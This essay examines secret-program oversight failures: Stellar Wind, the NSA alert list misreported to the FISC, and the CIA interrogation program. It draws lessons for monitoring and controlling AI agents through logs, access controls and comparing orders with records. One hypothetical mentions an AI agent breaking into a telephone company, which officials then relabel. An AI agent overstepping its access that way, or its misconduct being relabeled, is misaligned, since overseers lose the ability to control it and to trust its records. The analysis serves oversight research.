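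After Baker came across "strange, unattributed" language in the court's paperwork that hinted at a hidden program, the White House agreed to admit him, and then Lamberth, to the compartment. Ashcroft told Lamberth that nobody was asking the court to approve the program. Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, asked about the president's legal authority and was given a letter from Yoo that she could read at the White House but could not keep. By her account, the letter gave a broad overview but did not analyze the program's specifics.

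The court then had to keep the program's information from quietly supporting ordinary warrant applications. Baker asked lawyers to compile facts or change their filings but could not tell them why. Some were so uncomfortable that Baker reassigned their cases. Prosecutors had a similar problem. Criminal defendants are entitled to certain evidence the government holds, but for more than two years no terrorism prosecutor knew that Stellar Wind might have produced such evidence.

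The NSA's general counsel told the inspectors general that Bush would not allow the agency's inspector general to learn of the program before August 2002. Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to give the inspector general access while the program's length was uncertain and its operations unsettled, but he later had to "make a case" to the White House for granting it. Once it had access, the inspector general's office carried out three investigations of specific violations and ten reviews of the program's controls. In 2005 it compared the telephone numbers and addresses approved for interception with those the NSA was intercepting, and found errors. It also urged Hayden to report violations to the president.

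Congress received 49 briefings by January 2007, but only 17 of them came before the press disclosed the program. Hayden said that no one in these briefings ever suggested stopping it, which is weak evidence of informed consent. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, sent Cheney a handwritten letter. Rockefeller could not consult staff or a lawyer, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy and published it after the program became public. The letter did not stop the program, but it is a record from the time showing that not everyone briefed had agreed.

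### New readers find the gap

When Yoo left in 2003, the White House picked another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to replace him. Philbin soon noticed a gap in Yoo's argument that FISA did not expressly cover wartime: Yoo had not mentioned a section of FISA about war. That section allows 15 days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. Yoo had also left out *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court's leading case on how far a president can act against Congress's wishes.

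Goldsmith, who joined the review in November, shared these concerns. Both lawyers were also troubled that Yoo's opinions did not adequately describe what the NSA was doing. Philbin advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while he and Goldsmith wrote a new opinion, and Goldsmith gave the same advice in December and January. In December the two lawyers took their doubts to Addington and Gonzales, who promised to "pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. Goldsmith also asked the White House to admit James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, to the program. According to Goldsmith's notes, Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]", but they agreed in late January.

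On March 4, 2004, Ashcroft told Comey that the legal concerns were justified. Hours later Ashcroft was hospitalized with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting attorney general. The next day Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter saying that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". To answer the request, Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey compared the opinions with the NSA's actual activities. They concluded that the opinions did not accurately describe some of the activities, and so could not show that those activities were lawful.

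The authorizations had a similar problem, according to *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown* (Savage, 2015), a New York Times article based on newly released passages of the inspectors general's report. Bush's orders let the NSA "acquire" metadata only if at least one end of the communication was foreign or the particular message was linked to terrorism, but the agency was apparently collecting metadata about purely domestic communications in bulk. So even if Yoo was right about the president's powers, the president had not explicitly used them to approve this collection.

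The existing authorization was due to expire on March 11. At a White House meeting on March 9, according to Comey, Cheney warned that refusing to certify the program would risk "thousands" of lives. Comey would not certify it without changes. On March 10 the White House called in the Gang of Eight but invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the consensus was to continue the program. Three of the Democrats present later disputed that, and the inspectors general did not interview the congressional leaders to resolve the dispute.

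That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room, where Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin were already waiting. Ashcroft did not sign. He told Gonzales and Card that Comey was now the attorney general, but still objected to the program himself. FBI director Robert Mueller arrived moments later, and his notes record that Ashcroft also complained that the White House's compartment rules had barred him from getting the advice he needed.

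### What the March 11 renewal said about the past

Bush signed the renewal the next morning without the Justice Department's approval, and Gonzales certified it instead. The renewal said that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode FISA and other conflicting laws. It also made two claims about the previous two and a half years.

One concerned the word "acquire". The new text allowed the NSA to "obtain and retain" metadata in general, and defined a record as "acquired" only when an analyst searched for and retrieved it. Under this definition, the NSA could collect domestic records in bulk without having "acquired" the vast majority of them. Bush stated that the NSA had always worked this way, that the practice had been "known to and authorized by me", and that the new wording should count as part of the earlier authorizations.

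The other claim was that Ashcroft, by certifying those authorizations, had already approved the same activities. Ashcroft called the statement "inappropriate," and the White House dropped it from later renewals. In a memo that May, Ashcroft wrote that Philbin and Goldsmith had needed to explain some of the activities to him, and that until then he had certified the authorizations under a misimpression.

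Comey and Philbin said the new language was Addington's "fix". Comey later told senators in a closed session that someone was trying to "fix the record in some respect". The document carried its true date, and anyone who compared it with the earlier orders could see the change, much as with Reagan's December 1985 finding ratifying the missile flight. But it went further than that finding by inserting new words into old orders. An official could defend the AI agent that broke into a telephone company in the same way, by announcing that an agent "enters" a network only when a person reads the files it copied.

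Whether this was relabeling depends partly on what Bush knew. If he had understood and approved the bulk collection from the start, the renewal corrected badly drafted orders. Gonzales found it "hard to believe" that nobody at the Justice Department had understood what the NSA was doing, which fits that reading. But the wording of the earlier orders does not match the renewal's account of them, and the only other evidence for Bush's version is his own statement, made when the program depended on it. The claim about Ashcroft is easier to judge, because he contradicted it within weeks and a signature is poor evidence of approval when the signer does not know what it covers.

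Comey, Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on March 12 and, according to Comey, did not seem to have been fully informed of their concerns. On March 17 Bush agreed to modify some activities and end others. Two days later he withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk and gave the NSA a week to stop, according to a leaked NSA report cited by EFF, a digital rights group. The pause lasted about four months, until Kollar-Kotelly approved the collection in July under a court order with conditions on how analysts could search the records.

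### Disclosure, immunity and review

The public learned of the program on December 16, 2005, when The New York Times reported that Bush had let the NSA eavesdrop without court orders. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in Baker's office, came forward in 2008 as one of the newspaper's sources. He had not been read into the program, but he had become suspicious because certain wiretap applications went only to the court's chief judge, a restriction that helped protect the program's secrecy.

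Bush confirmed part of the story the next day. Officials called that part, the interception of international calls and emails, the "Terrorist Surveillance Program". The new name excluded the metadata collection, although a single authorization covered both. Gonzales, by then attorney general, could therefore tell senators later that the 2004 dispute had not concerned the program Bush had confirmed. The Justice Department's inspector general found that Gonzales had not intended to mislead Congress but that his testimony was misleading, and that the department had also raised concerns about the part Bush confirmed. An overseer who hears that a program had no problems should therefore ask which activities the name covers.

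Customers sued telephone companies that had helped the NSA. Congress stopped most of those cases with the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008. The law's protection covered assistance the companies had given between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007. A court had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that one of several grounds applied. One was that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that officials had determined it to be lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but did not have to decide whether the surveillance had been legal. A federal judge dismissed dozens of suits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

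Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had relied in good faith on the government's word during an emergency, and that other companies would refuse to help next time if these ones had to pay damages. Opponents answered that the lawsuits were one of the few ways to get a public ruling on the program. The companies' case is reasonable, since they could not have read Yoo's opinions. But the immunity gave legal force to the government's description of the program even if it was inaccurate. In 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that one letter to the companies had cited the White House counsel's judgment instead of the attorney general's, and under the new law that assurance could be enough for immunity.

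The same act ordered the review by the inspectors general, who interviewed about 200 people and read the authorizations, legal opinions and officials' notes from the time. Several central figures, including Yoo, Ashcroft, Addington, Card and Tenet, declined to talk or did not reply. This made the notes of Goldsmith and Mueller especially valuable, because both men had recorded the dispute before anyone knew how it would end.

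### Did the secrecy protect a useful program?

Supporters of the program made two plausible arguments. Hayden and other senior officials said it closed a dangerous gap between foreign and domestic intelligence, and that getting FISC orders took too long. Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that if the program had existed earlier, the NSA would "almost certainly" have identified and located two of the September 11 hijackers. Supporters also feared that terrorists would change how they communicated if they learned what the NSA could intercept.

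The FBI studied a sample of the leads it received from the program between 2001 and 2005 and found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, which it defined as identifying a terrorist, getting a suspect deported or developing an informant. Mueller replied that a program should not be dismissed because of its hit rate, and a single good lead could indeed matter a great deal. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program had some value but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the agency had no system for tracking the program's usefulness.

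The secrecy also made the program less useful. CIA officials said too few working-level analysts had access, and FBI agents complained the leads reached them with too little detail. Some analysts did not know which reports came from the program, so it was harder for them to give it credit.

A need to hide methods from al-Qaeda does not explain why the head of the Office of Legal Counsel could not check a deputy's work. Shortly after Bush signed the first authorization, Hayden explained it to 80 or 90 people in an NSA conference room. But during the program's first 19 months, only three people at the Justice Department, excluding the FBI, were cleared for the program, and only one of them wrote the legal opinions. The department's inspector general called this reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

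Many of the people with access to the compartment needed it to run the program, and very few had reason to doubt the program. Philbin found flaws in the legal analysis within months of gaining access. But Ashcroft, the presiding judges and the committee leaders had access earlier and did not expose the mismatch between the legal opinions and orders and the actual collection, so formally granting access is not enough. The people who found the mismatch could compare those documents with a detailed account of the collection, and had colleagues who could check their reasoning. An overseer reviewing a secret AI operation could start by asking who had access and when, and looking for someone independent who had been able to read both the agent's orders and its logs.

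## The NSA phone-record alert list: an automated system misdescribed to its court

In May 2006 the FISC began supervising the bulk collection of American telephone records, which had started under Stellar Wind. The court set written rules and received regular reports on the NSA's compliance. For almost two and a half years, those reports misdescribed an automated part of the system. Software broke one of the court's rules, and the officials who told the court otherwise apparently believed what they wrote. That makes this the closest of the older cases to what could happen with AI.

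### The rule and the list

Under the court's order, telephone companies sent the NSA the metadata of their calls every day. Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation. The judges allowed this largely because the government had promised to restrict how it used the records. Analysts could search them only by starting from a telephone number for which known facts supported a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with certain terrorist organizations. If the NSA believed that an American used the number, the suspicion could not be based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment, such as political speech. From an approved number, analysts could follow the chain of contacts for up to three steps.

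The NSA had built the alert list before the order, to help analysts decide which records to look at first. It held numbers that interested counterterrorism staff, including many that the agency was already targeting under other powers. Each day, software compared the list with the incoming records and flagged any match. If the listed number was approved, the software could trace its contacts automatically. If not, an analyst received an alert and considered whether the number met the standard.

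According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the alert list held 17,835 numbers on January 15, 2009, of which the NSA had approved 1,935, or about 11 percent, as meeting the required standard. A later NSA review gave the same breakdown.

The practical harm is hard to judge. The NSA told the court that none of the 275 reports it had sent to other agencies came from a chain that started with an unapproved number. But the software had checked Americans' call records every day against thousands of numbers that nobody had shown to be suspicious enough. At first it hid the American number from the analyst who received an alert, but the NSA dropped that precaution in January 2008.

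### Why the reports were wrong

The software did more than the court had allowed. The judges could have dealt with that in 2006 if they had known, but the NSA told them in its reports that every foreign number on the list met the standard. The reports were false because the people responsible for them did not compare what the software did with what the court had read about it.

The first report, dated August 18, 2006, put the list at 3,980 numbers. The December 2008 report put it at 27,090, although the real list held fewer than 18,000 about ten weeks after that count. Both figures given to the court were accurate counts of a different record, the "station table", in which the NSA kept its decisions on which numbers met the standard.

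The error began with two lawyers. The day after the court's first order, the NSA's signals intelligence staff asked the agency's lawyers to approve their procedures for the new records. A close reading of the procedures would have shown that the alert list included unapproved numbers. One lawyer approved them that day and added a reminder that analysts needed an approved number to search the archive. In August another lawyer drafted the report to the court and apparently assumed that the list worked like a similar one in another NSA program. He emailed the draft to colleagues and asked them to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true".

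The main reviewer on the operational side knew that part of the list was unapproved. But lawyers had written the passage and had already approved the procedures, so the reviewer assumed the passage was legally correct. Nobody changed it, and the NSA repeated the description in later reports.

The NSA's inspector general came close to preventing this. In April 2006, before the first order, the inspector general's office suggested that the order spell out how the alert process worked, but the NSA did not act on the suggestion. Later that year, the office reviewed the program's controls but focused on searches of the archive, because signals intelligence staff had told it in writing that the numbers on the alert list met the standard.

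NSA director Keith Alexander gave the court a list of eleven people who knew, or might have known, before January 9, 2009 that the software used unapproved numbers. Most had known since May 2006. Five of them, including two lawyers, were also on the distribution list for the reports and so could have known that the court was being misled, though this doesn't prove that they read the reports. Alexander found no sign that anyone had meant to deceive the court, but his agency was investigating itself while a judge considered contempt proceedings, so it had a strong motive to reach that conclusion. Still, an honest mistake seems more likely than a lie. The 2006 procedures and the Saturday email were both written before anyone needed an excuse, and NSA staff described the list accurately as soon as someone asked the right question.

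### How the problem surfaced

That happened on January 9, 2009, when Justice Department lawyers visited the NSA for a briefing on the program. Department representatives had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions, and the NSA had no record that unapproved numbers were discussed at any of them. This time the lawyers asked about the alert process, and they noticed that the explanation from a member of the signals intelligence staff did not match the reports to the court. They emailed the NSA that day to check, received confirmation on January 14 and notified the court on January 15.

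The NSA then tried to repair the software but loaded the wrong list into it. On January 24 it shut the alert process down.

Judge Reggie Walton called the matter an apparent "flagrant violation" in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident Dated January 15, 2009* (2009). He put seven questions to the government, including which officials had known about the unapproved numbers, when each had learned of them, and why none of the three NSA offices responsible for oversight had found the problem.

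### The word "archived"

In its reply, the government admitted that its descriptions had been inaccurate and that the orders had not allowed the NSA to use the list as it did. The orders restricted access to "archived data", and the government said NSA staff normally used that term for records that had reached the databases where analysts work. The software checked records as they came in, so by its account the staff had believed that the standard did not yet apply.

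Walton rejected this interpretation in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of March 2, writing that it "strains credulity". He could not see why the court would make a central safeguard depend on which database held a record. The NSA also decided when to archive the records, so its interpretation would have made compliance optional. Alexander had added that the lawyers' approval of the list was unsurprising, because the NSA used similar procedures for other intelligence. Walton replied that, if so, the NSA had gone wrong by treating these records like any others, despite the court's special rules for them, and not by misunderstanding a word.

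The explanation probably predates 2009. The lawyer who approved the procedures in May 2006 had quoted the sentence about "archived data" in a footnote, and Bush's 2004 renewal of Stellar Wind had redefined the word "acquire" in a similar way. But a narrow reading of "archived" can explain only why the NSA ran the software. If officials thought the standard did not apply to the list, they had no reason to tell the court that every number on it met the standard. To explain that statement, the government had to rely on the lawyer's mistaken assumption about how the list worked.

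### A system that nobody fully understood

Alexander also told the court that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. This is in some ways worse than the false reports, because even a careful and honest author could not have written a reliable one. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with enough certainty whether the agency was following the rules.

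Other violations supported his view. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA changed its software so that analysts had to deliberately turn on access to the records. One analyst failed to install the new version, and two others later searched with 280 more unapproved numbers. In February 2009, the NSA discovered a second automated tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The tool merged the results with data from other programs, so its users could not tell that they were seeing records under the court's control.

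Walton wrote that the safeguards had been broken so often that this part of the program "has never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting records because the government insisted that they were vital to national security, but he barred analysts from searching them without the court's approval. Analysts could search without approval only if someone's life was in imminent danger, and the government then had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the records to maintain the data and test repairs. Walton ordered the government to report on a full review of the system, with sworn evidence that the repairs worked and that the records were worth collecting. He would not accept new software as proof that the NSA had fixed the problem.

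### What the review found

The NSA (2009) finished this review in June. A team of technical, legal and operational staff diagrammed the whole system, divided it into eight main components and 248 smaller ones, and compared them with 93 requirements. They found nine new areas of concern and no single cause. They mainly blamed "a basic lack of shared understanding" among the people who ran the program, built it, advised on it and oversaw it. They also noted that oversight had focused on what analysts did with the records, which helps explain why nobody had caught the automated tools.

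The NSA's compliance office had never audited one of the databases because it did not know the database existed. Sample audits later found no improper searches there. The agency had also marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the legal review the court required. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to search results in which the NSA had left Americans' identifying details. This access predated the 2006 order, and nobody had changed it to fit the new rules. The NSA removed the link to the results in the summer of 2008, but anyone who had kept the web address could still open the page until June 2009.

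According to the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), filed in August, the NSA had by then cut off every automated tool's access to the records. It had also installed software called the Emphatic Access Restriction, which looked up each search's starting number in the station table before it ran and blocked the search if the number was not approved. The NSA appointed a director of compliance. The court's orders now required the agency to brief its technical staff, as well as its analysts, on the restrictions, and to get permission from the court and the Justice Department before it automated any searches again.

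On September 3 the court stopped requiring case-by-case approval, according to an official index of the filings republished by PogoWasRight. Homan and Kincaid (2014), summarizing the case, noted that the NSA told the court of several more instances of mishandled data that month. The NSA returned to automation in 2012, this time with the court's approval. emptywheel's *Ancient History*, a blog post that quotes a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, describes a system that traced the contacts of all approved numbers and put the results in a single store for analysts.

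The public learned of the alert list in September 2013, when the government released the court papers. In the Los Angeles Times' *NSA admits wrongly adding 16,000 phone numbers to ‘alert list’* (2013), officials pointed out that the agency had admitted its mistakes and acted to correct them. The agency had done both, but it had taken more than two years to notice the mistakes.

### Outside advisers for the court

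Throughout the affair, the court heard only from the government. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 partly changed this. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the FISC and its court of review must now designate at least five outside advisers, called *amici curiae*. They can advise on legal or technical questions, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it explains why that would be inappropriate. It may also appoint one in other cases.

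The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists a digital forensics specialist and several founders or technology chiefs of security companies, whom the court designated in 2018 and 2021. It also lists David Kris, who signed the August 2009 report on the NSA's repairs when he was a Justice Department official.

A technologist could have exposed the false reports by comparing the alert list with the station table. But the court would first have needed a reason to appoint one, and the reports made the list look unremarkable. An adviser who read only the government's filings would have seen the same false description as the judges.

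A 2026 ruling suggests that the problem persists. On March 17 a FISC judge renewed approval of surveillance under Section 702 but objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process intercepted messages, according to The American Prospect (2026), citing a New York Times report. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on searches for Americans' information, concluded that the FBI, NSA and CIA had all published incomplete counts of those searches for 2025. It also thinks that any abuse of the tools is probably going undetected. If its reading of the ruling is right, overseers again received wrong numbers because of automated tools, eleven years after Congress created the advisers.

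### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from her book, Deeks describes a very similar episode, without AI, in which officials misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misrepresented them to the FISC. With neural networks, she argues, "it is easy to see how that kind of legal error will become common". She expects lawyers to find it harder to learn what an algorithm takes into account, and power to shift from them to engineers. Deeks may have a different episode in mind, because she does not name the case and attributes the error to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, whereas the 2009 filings place the alert-list error inside the NSA. Her argument applies to the alert list too.

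The alert list is awkward evidence for her, though, because the software followed fixed rules, and anyone who read the procedures closely could have seen that the report to the court was wrong. The NSA misdescribed the system because no one carefully compared the report with the procedures. An agency could make the same mistake with an AI system, however well its engineers understood it.

AI would make the mistake harder to correct. A neural network's behavior comes from numerical settings learned in training, which contain no readable rule that a lawyer could compare with a court order. Engineers can test the system, but only on the cases they think of. In 2006 an NSA lawyer could have read the procedures and looked at the list to check the claim that the software used only approved numbers. If an AI agent chose its own searches, the lawyer would have to trust the tests or rely on some control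 outside the agent.

The Emphatic Access Restriction was such a control. It blocked searches that started from unapproved numbers, whichever tool requested them, so nobody had to understand the tool. The same restriction could stop an AI agent from running such a search. It would still depend on an accurate station table, and the NSA had wrongly marked thousands of numbers in that table as approved. In 2009 the restriction also did not yet cover every database that held the records. It controlled only where a search began, so it could not prevent an agent from misusing the results of a permitted search.

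Overseers could still check past conduct by comparing a log of the agent's searches with the list of approved numbers. Descriptions of how the system works would be less dependable, since even an accurate one could become false after the developer updated the model.

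## The CIA interrogation program: official briefings compared with raw records

From 2002 to 2008 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. Until September 2006 the CIA briefed only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on the interrogations, and for some time afterward the other members also had to rely on what CIA officials told them. Then the committee's staff read the agency's cables, the messages officers in the prisons and at headquarters sent each other during the interrogations. The cables contradicted the briefings so badly that the committee spent more than five years on a full investigation.

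The Senate Intelligence Committee published the executive summary of its *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* in December 2014. The summary is about 500 pages. The full study, which remains classified, has more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes, and draws on more than six million pages of CIA records.

### The tapes that led to the cables

In 2002 CIA officers videotaped their interrogations of Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah, the program's first prisoner. The CIA Office of Inspector General (2004), the only overseer known to have watched the tapes, reviewed 92 of them and conducted over 100 interviews for a report on the program. It found that officers had used the waterboard, which simulates drowning, differently from how the CIA had described it to the Justice Department.

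Others who asked about tapes got answers that covered only current practice. In June 2003 David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, told the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, that he had heard of tapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogations. Muller replied that tapes "were not being made", but did not mention that the 2002 tapes were in storage. In November 2006 CIA witnesses told the Senate committee that the agency did not videotape interrogations, again without mentioning past practice. Officers had destroyed the tapes a year earlier on the orders of Jose Rodriguez, who headed the CIA's clandestine service. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee during the study, said in a speech on the day the summary came out that CIA emails show officers destroyed the tapes shortly after agency lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them (Feinstein, 2014, *Senate Select Committee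 on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*).

The committee learned of the tapes' destruction from The New York Times in December 2007. The CIA claimed it had told the committee at the November 2006 hearing, but the committee's transcript showed that it had not. Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, testified that destroying the tapes had been acceptable, partly because Congress had not asked for them. He added that the cables were "a more than adequate representation of the tapes" and offered to let the committee read them.

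Hayden probably meant this to settle the matter, but two staff members from each party began reading the records, and by early 2009 they had written an account of 17 days in August 2002 when the CIA interrogated Abu Zubaydah around the clock. In March the committee voted 14–1 for a full study. The terms of reference required the staff to evaluate whether officials had accurately described the program "as it was carried out in practice", which meant comparing the briefings with the records.

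### What officials said and what the records showed

Hayden's testimony of April 12, 2007 is the easiest briefing to check, because an appendix to the study compares it with CIA records. The Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) reports roughly three dozen inaccurate statements in that testimony. The table gives examples from several years of briefings and letters.

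| Subject | What CIA officials said | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prisoners | Fewer than 100 | At least 119 |
| Start of interrogations | Interrogators began with an open, non-threatening approach | They often used the harsh techniques immediately |
| Training | Interrogators completed more than 250 hours before facing a prisoner | Training began over three months after the techniques were first used |
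| Food | Prisoners always got at least 1,000 calories a day | No minimum existed until May 2004, and draft guidelines from 2003 let officers withhold food for one or two days |
| Sleep deprivation | Worrying mental effects did not appear in the first 100 hours | At least three prisoners hallucinated in under 96 hours |
| Views of Congress | No member briefed on the program had said it should stop | Senator John McCain had told CIA officials that he could not support it |

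A reader could make each of these comparisons with only the briefing and the right cable, guideline or list, without knowing anyone's motives. Even the number of prisoners was hard to establish, though, because the CIA had never compiled a complete list of the people it held, so the committee had to build one.

The CIA had given the Justice Department similar misinformation. In 2002 it told the department that Abu Zubaydah was the "third or fourth man" in al-Qaeda. That claim came from a single source who had already taken it back, and a CIA lawyer had received an email about the retraction three weeks before the department issued its legal opinion. The CIA also said its interrogators were "certain" that he was hiding information about planned attacks. The interrogators had written that they aimed to reach "a high degree of confidence" that he was *not* hiding anything.

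It is unclear when President Bush learned of the specific techniques. According to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed him on them before April 2006, when interrogators had already used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners. But Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he had approved the techniques in 2002. A missing record is weaker evidence than a record that contradicts a briefing, since a conversation may go unrecorded. The White House also had the details withheld from the secretaries of state and defense until September 2003. A CIA email from that July reported fears that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he knew.

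The largest dispute is over whether the techniques worked. The committee examined 20 cases in which the CIA had credited the techniques with stopping a plot or catching a terrorist, and rejected the claim in all 20. It found that in some cases, nothing prisoners said had contributed to the success. In the others, the CIA either had the information from another source or had obtained it from the prisoner before using the techniques.

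For example, the CIA told the Justice Department that the techniques had led Abu Zubaydah to identify Jose Padilla, an American whom the government accused of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb". In 2008 the committee asked why the CIA had said this, since Abu Zubaydah had given the information to FBI agents earlier. CIA staff drafted an answer admitting that an agency lawyer had "simply inadvertently reported this wrong". The CIA never sent it, and in October it told the committee that it would not answer the written questions. In 2013 the agency defended the original claim. The committee could see the contradiction only because its staff had found the unsent draft.

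### Ten approved techniques, and the others

On September 17, 2001, Bush had authorized the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The covert action document granting that authority did not mention interrogation, and at least 26 of the 119 prisoners did not meet the document's standard for detention. The agency relied on the Justice Department to approve the interrogations, and it had some reason to want that approval in writing. In July 2002, CIA officials circulated a draft letter to the attorney general, according to a passage of the study published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group. In it, they acknowledged that the torture statute would prohibit the "aggressive methods" they wanted to use unless they could plead necessity or self-defense. The study found no sign that anyone sent the letter.

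On August 1, 2002 the department issued two opinions. One was a general reading of the torture statute, addressed to the White House. The other, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah:

- grasping him by the collar, holding his face still and slapping it
- "walling", or pushing him against a wall
- confining him in a small box, with or without insects (the opinion counted these as two techniques)
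- making him stand against a wall or hold stress positions
- depriving him of sleep
- waterboarding him

The opinion relied on facts the CIA had supplied, and said its advice "would not necessarily apply" if those facts changed. The CIA departed from the opinion in three ways. It used the techniques on other prisoners before July 2003, when the attorney general said the opinion's principles could extend to them. It used approved techniques more harshly or more often than it had described. It also used techniques that the opinion did not mention, including forced nudity, restricted diets, slaps to the abdomen and dousing with cold water. The CIA first described these additional techniques to the Justice Department on July 30, 2004, almost two years after the opinion. The department approved them that August for one prisoner, Janat Gul.

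Interrogators used the techniques on at least 17 prisoners without going through headquarters' approval process. At a prison the study calls COBALT, untrained officers used methods that never became part of the official program. A prisoner they had chained half naked to a concrete floor died there in November 2002, apparently of hypothermia.

The inspector general's 2004 report briefly raised the question of whether the techniques were authorized. Jack Goldsmith, the Justice Department lawyer who had challenged Stellar Wind that spring, wrote to the CIA in May that its practice might not have matched the assumptions in the opinion. The agency suspended the techniques. In July, Attorney General John Ashcroft reapproved nine of the ten for use on Gul in a one-paragraph letter with no legal analysis. He left out waterboarding because the CIA had not used it in the way the department first approved.

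Those 2004 approvals came late but carried their real dates. The relabeling came in June 2008, when the CIA told the committee in writing that the Justice Department had evaluated all its interrogation techniques "during the time of their use" and found them lawful. That was false for nudity, diets and dousing, as the agency's own letter of July 2004 showed. The statement may have started as an error, if its writer had forgotten the delay between use and approval. A reader who saw only the legal opinions could easily have believed it, since by 2008 an opinion existed for every technique on the official list. Readers could find the delay only if they knew when interrogators had first used each technique, and that information was in the cables.

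Few people faced consequences. After the death at COBALT, headquarters overruled a recommendation to discipline an officer, saying the CIA had been "motivated to extract any and all operational information." Attorney General Eric Holder widened a criminal inquiry in 2009 but said the government would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the Justice Department's advice. The prosecutor declined to bring charges over the tapes, and the inquiry ended in 2012 without charges over the interrogations, even against officers who had gone beyond that advice.

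### A study without interviews

The CIA (2013) responded to the study in about 130 pages. It accepted that it had managed the program badly at first, but said it had fixed the problems by early 2003. It also conceded that some of its statements had been false. *Twelve Errors (and Counting) in “Rebuttal”*, by Human Rights First, an advocacy group opposed to torture, quotes a passage in which the agency agreed that some of its claims about the "Second Wave" plot, an alleged plan to fly an airliner into a West Coast building, had been incorrect.

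According to Time, the CIA disputed the committee's findings in all but two of the 20 cases and argued that nobody could know whether gentler methods would have produced the same information. John Brennan, the director when the study came out, maintained that interrogations of prisoners who underwent the techniques had helped save lives. This is more careful than the CIA's older claim that the techniques themselves had produced intelligence available nowhere else. The Los Angeles Times' *Torture report* (2014) noted that he also admitted the agency had never made "a comprehensive and independent analysis" of whether the techniques worked.

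Six Republican members of the committee went further, writing in a dissent quoted by the Washington Free Beacon's *Minority Report* that they had "no doubt" the program had saved lives and weakened al-Qaeda. They also thought the study was biased and cited Brennan, who, before becoming director, had told the committee's vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, that it read like a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). In *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) described their views as a critique of the study's analysis and conclusions; they did not conduct a rival investigation.

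Their best-known objection is that the committee interviewed no one. People who ran the program could have explained what a terse cable meant, what they had said aloud, or why they believed a claim that turned out to be wrong. The Republicans had also stopped taking part in the research in 2009, so they were not checking how the staff chose and read the documents.

Feinstein replied that the criminal inquiry had made interviews impractical. Anything officers told the committee could have exposed them to prosecution, the Justice Department would not coordinate with the committee, and the CIA would not order its employees to appear. She also argued that records made at the time were more reliable than memories a decade later. Finally, the staff had used CIA testimony, the agency's response, and reports of interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history program, including those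 with former director George Tenet, Rodriguez and Muller.

That answers most of the objection. Feinstein wrote in her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study that the obstacle had lasted until the study was largely final. But the criminal inquiry closed in August 2012, more than two years before publication, and the committee could have used some of that time to question the people it criticized most. Interviews might have changed its judgments about good faith, or about how much one prisoner's answers had contributed to an arrest. They would have been much less likely to change the number of prisoners or the date on which the CIA first told the Justice Department about dousing.

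The records had weaknesses too. COBALT kept almost no detailed records of its interrogations in 2002, and other prisons recorded less and less over time. Officers who disliked what they saw were sometimes discouraged from writing it down. When some protested, Rodriguez, then in charge of counterterrorism, warned them to keep "speculative language as to the legality of given activities" out of cables, according to the National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released*. The people who wrote the cables also had an interest in making the interrogations look professional. Such omissions would usually have made the program look better than it was, so they give little reason to doubt the cables that described brutality.

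### The CIA searches the committee's files

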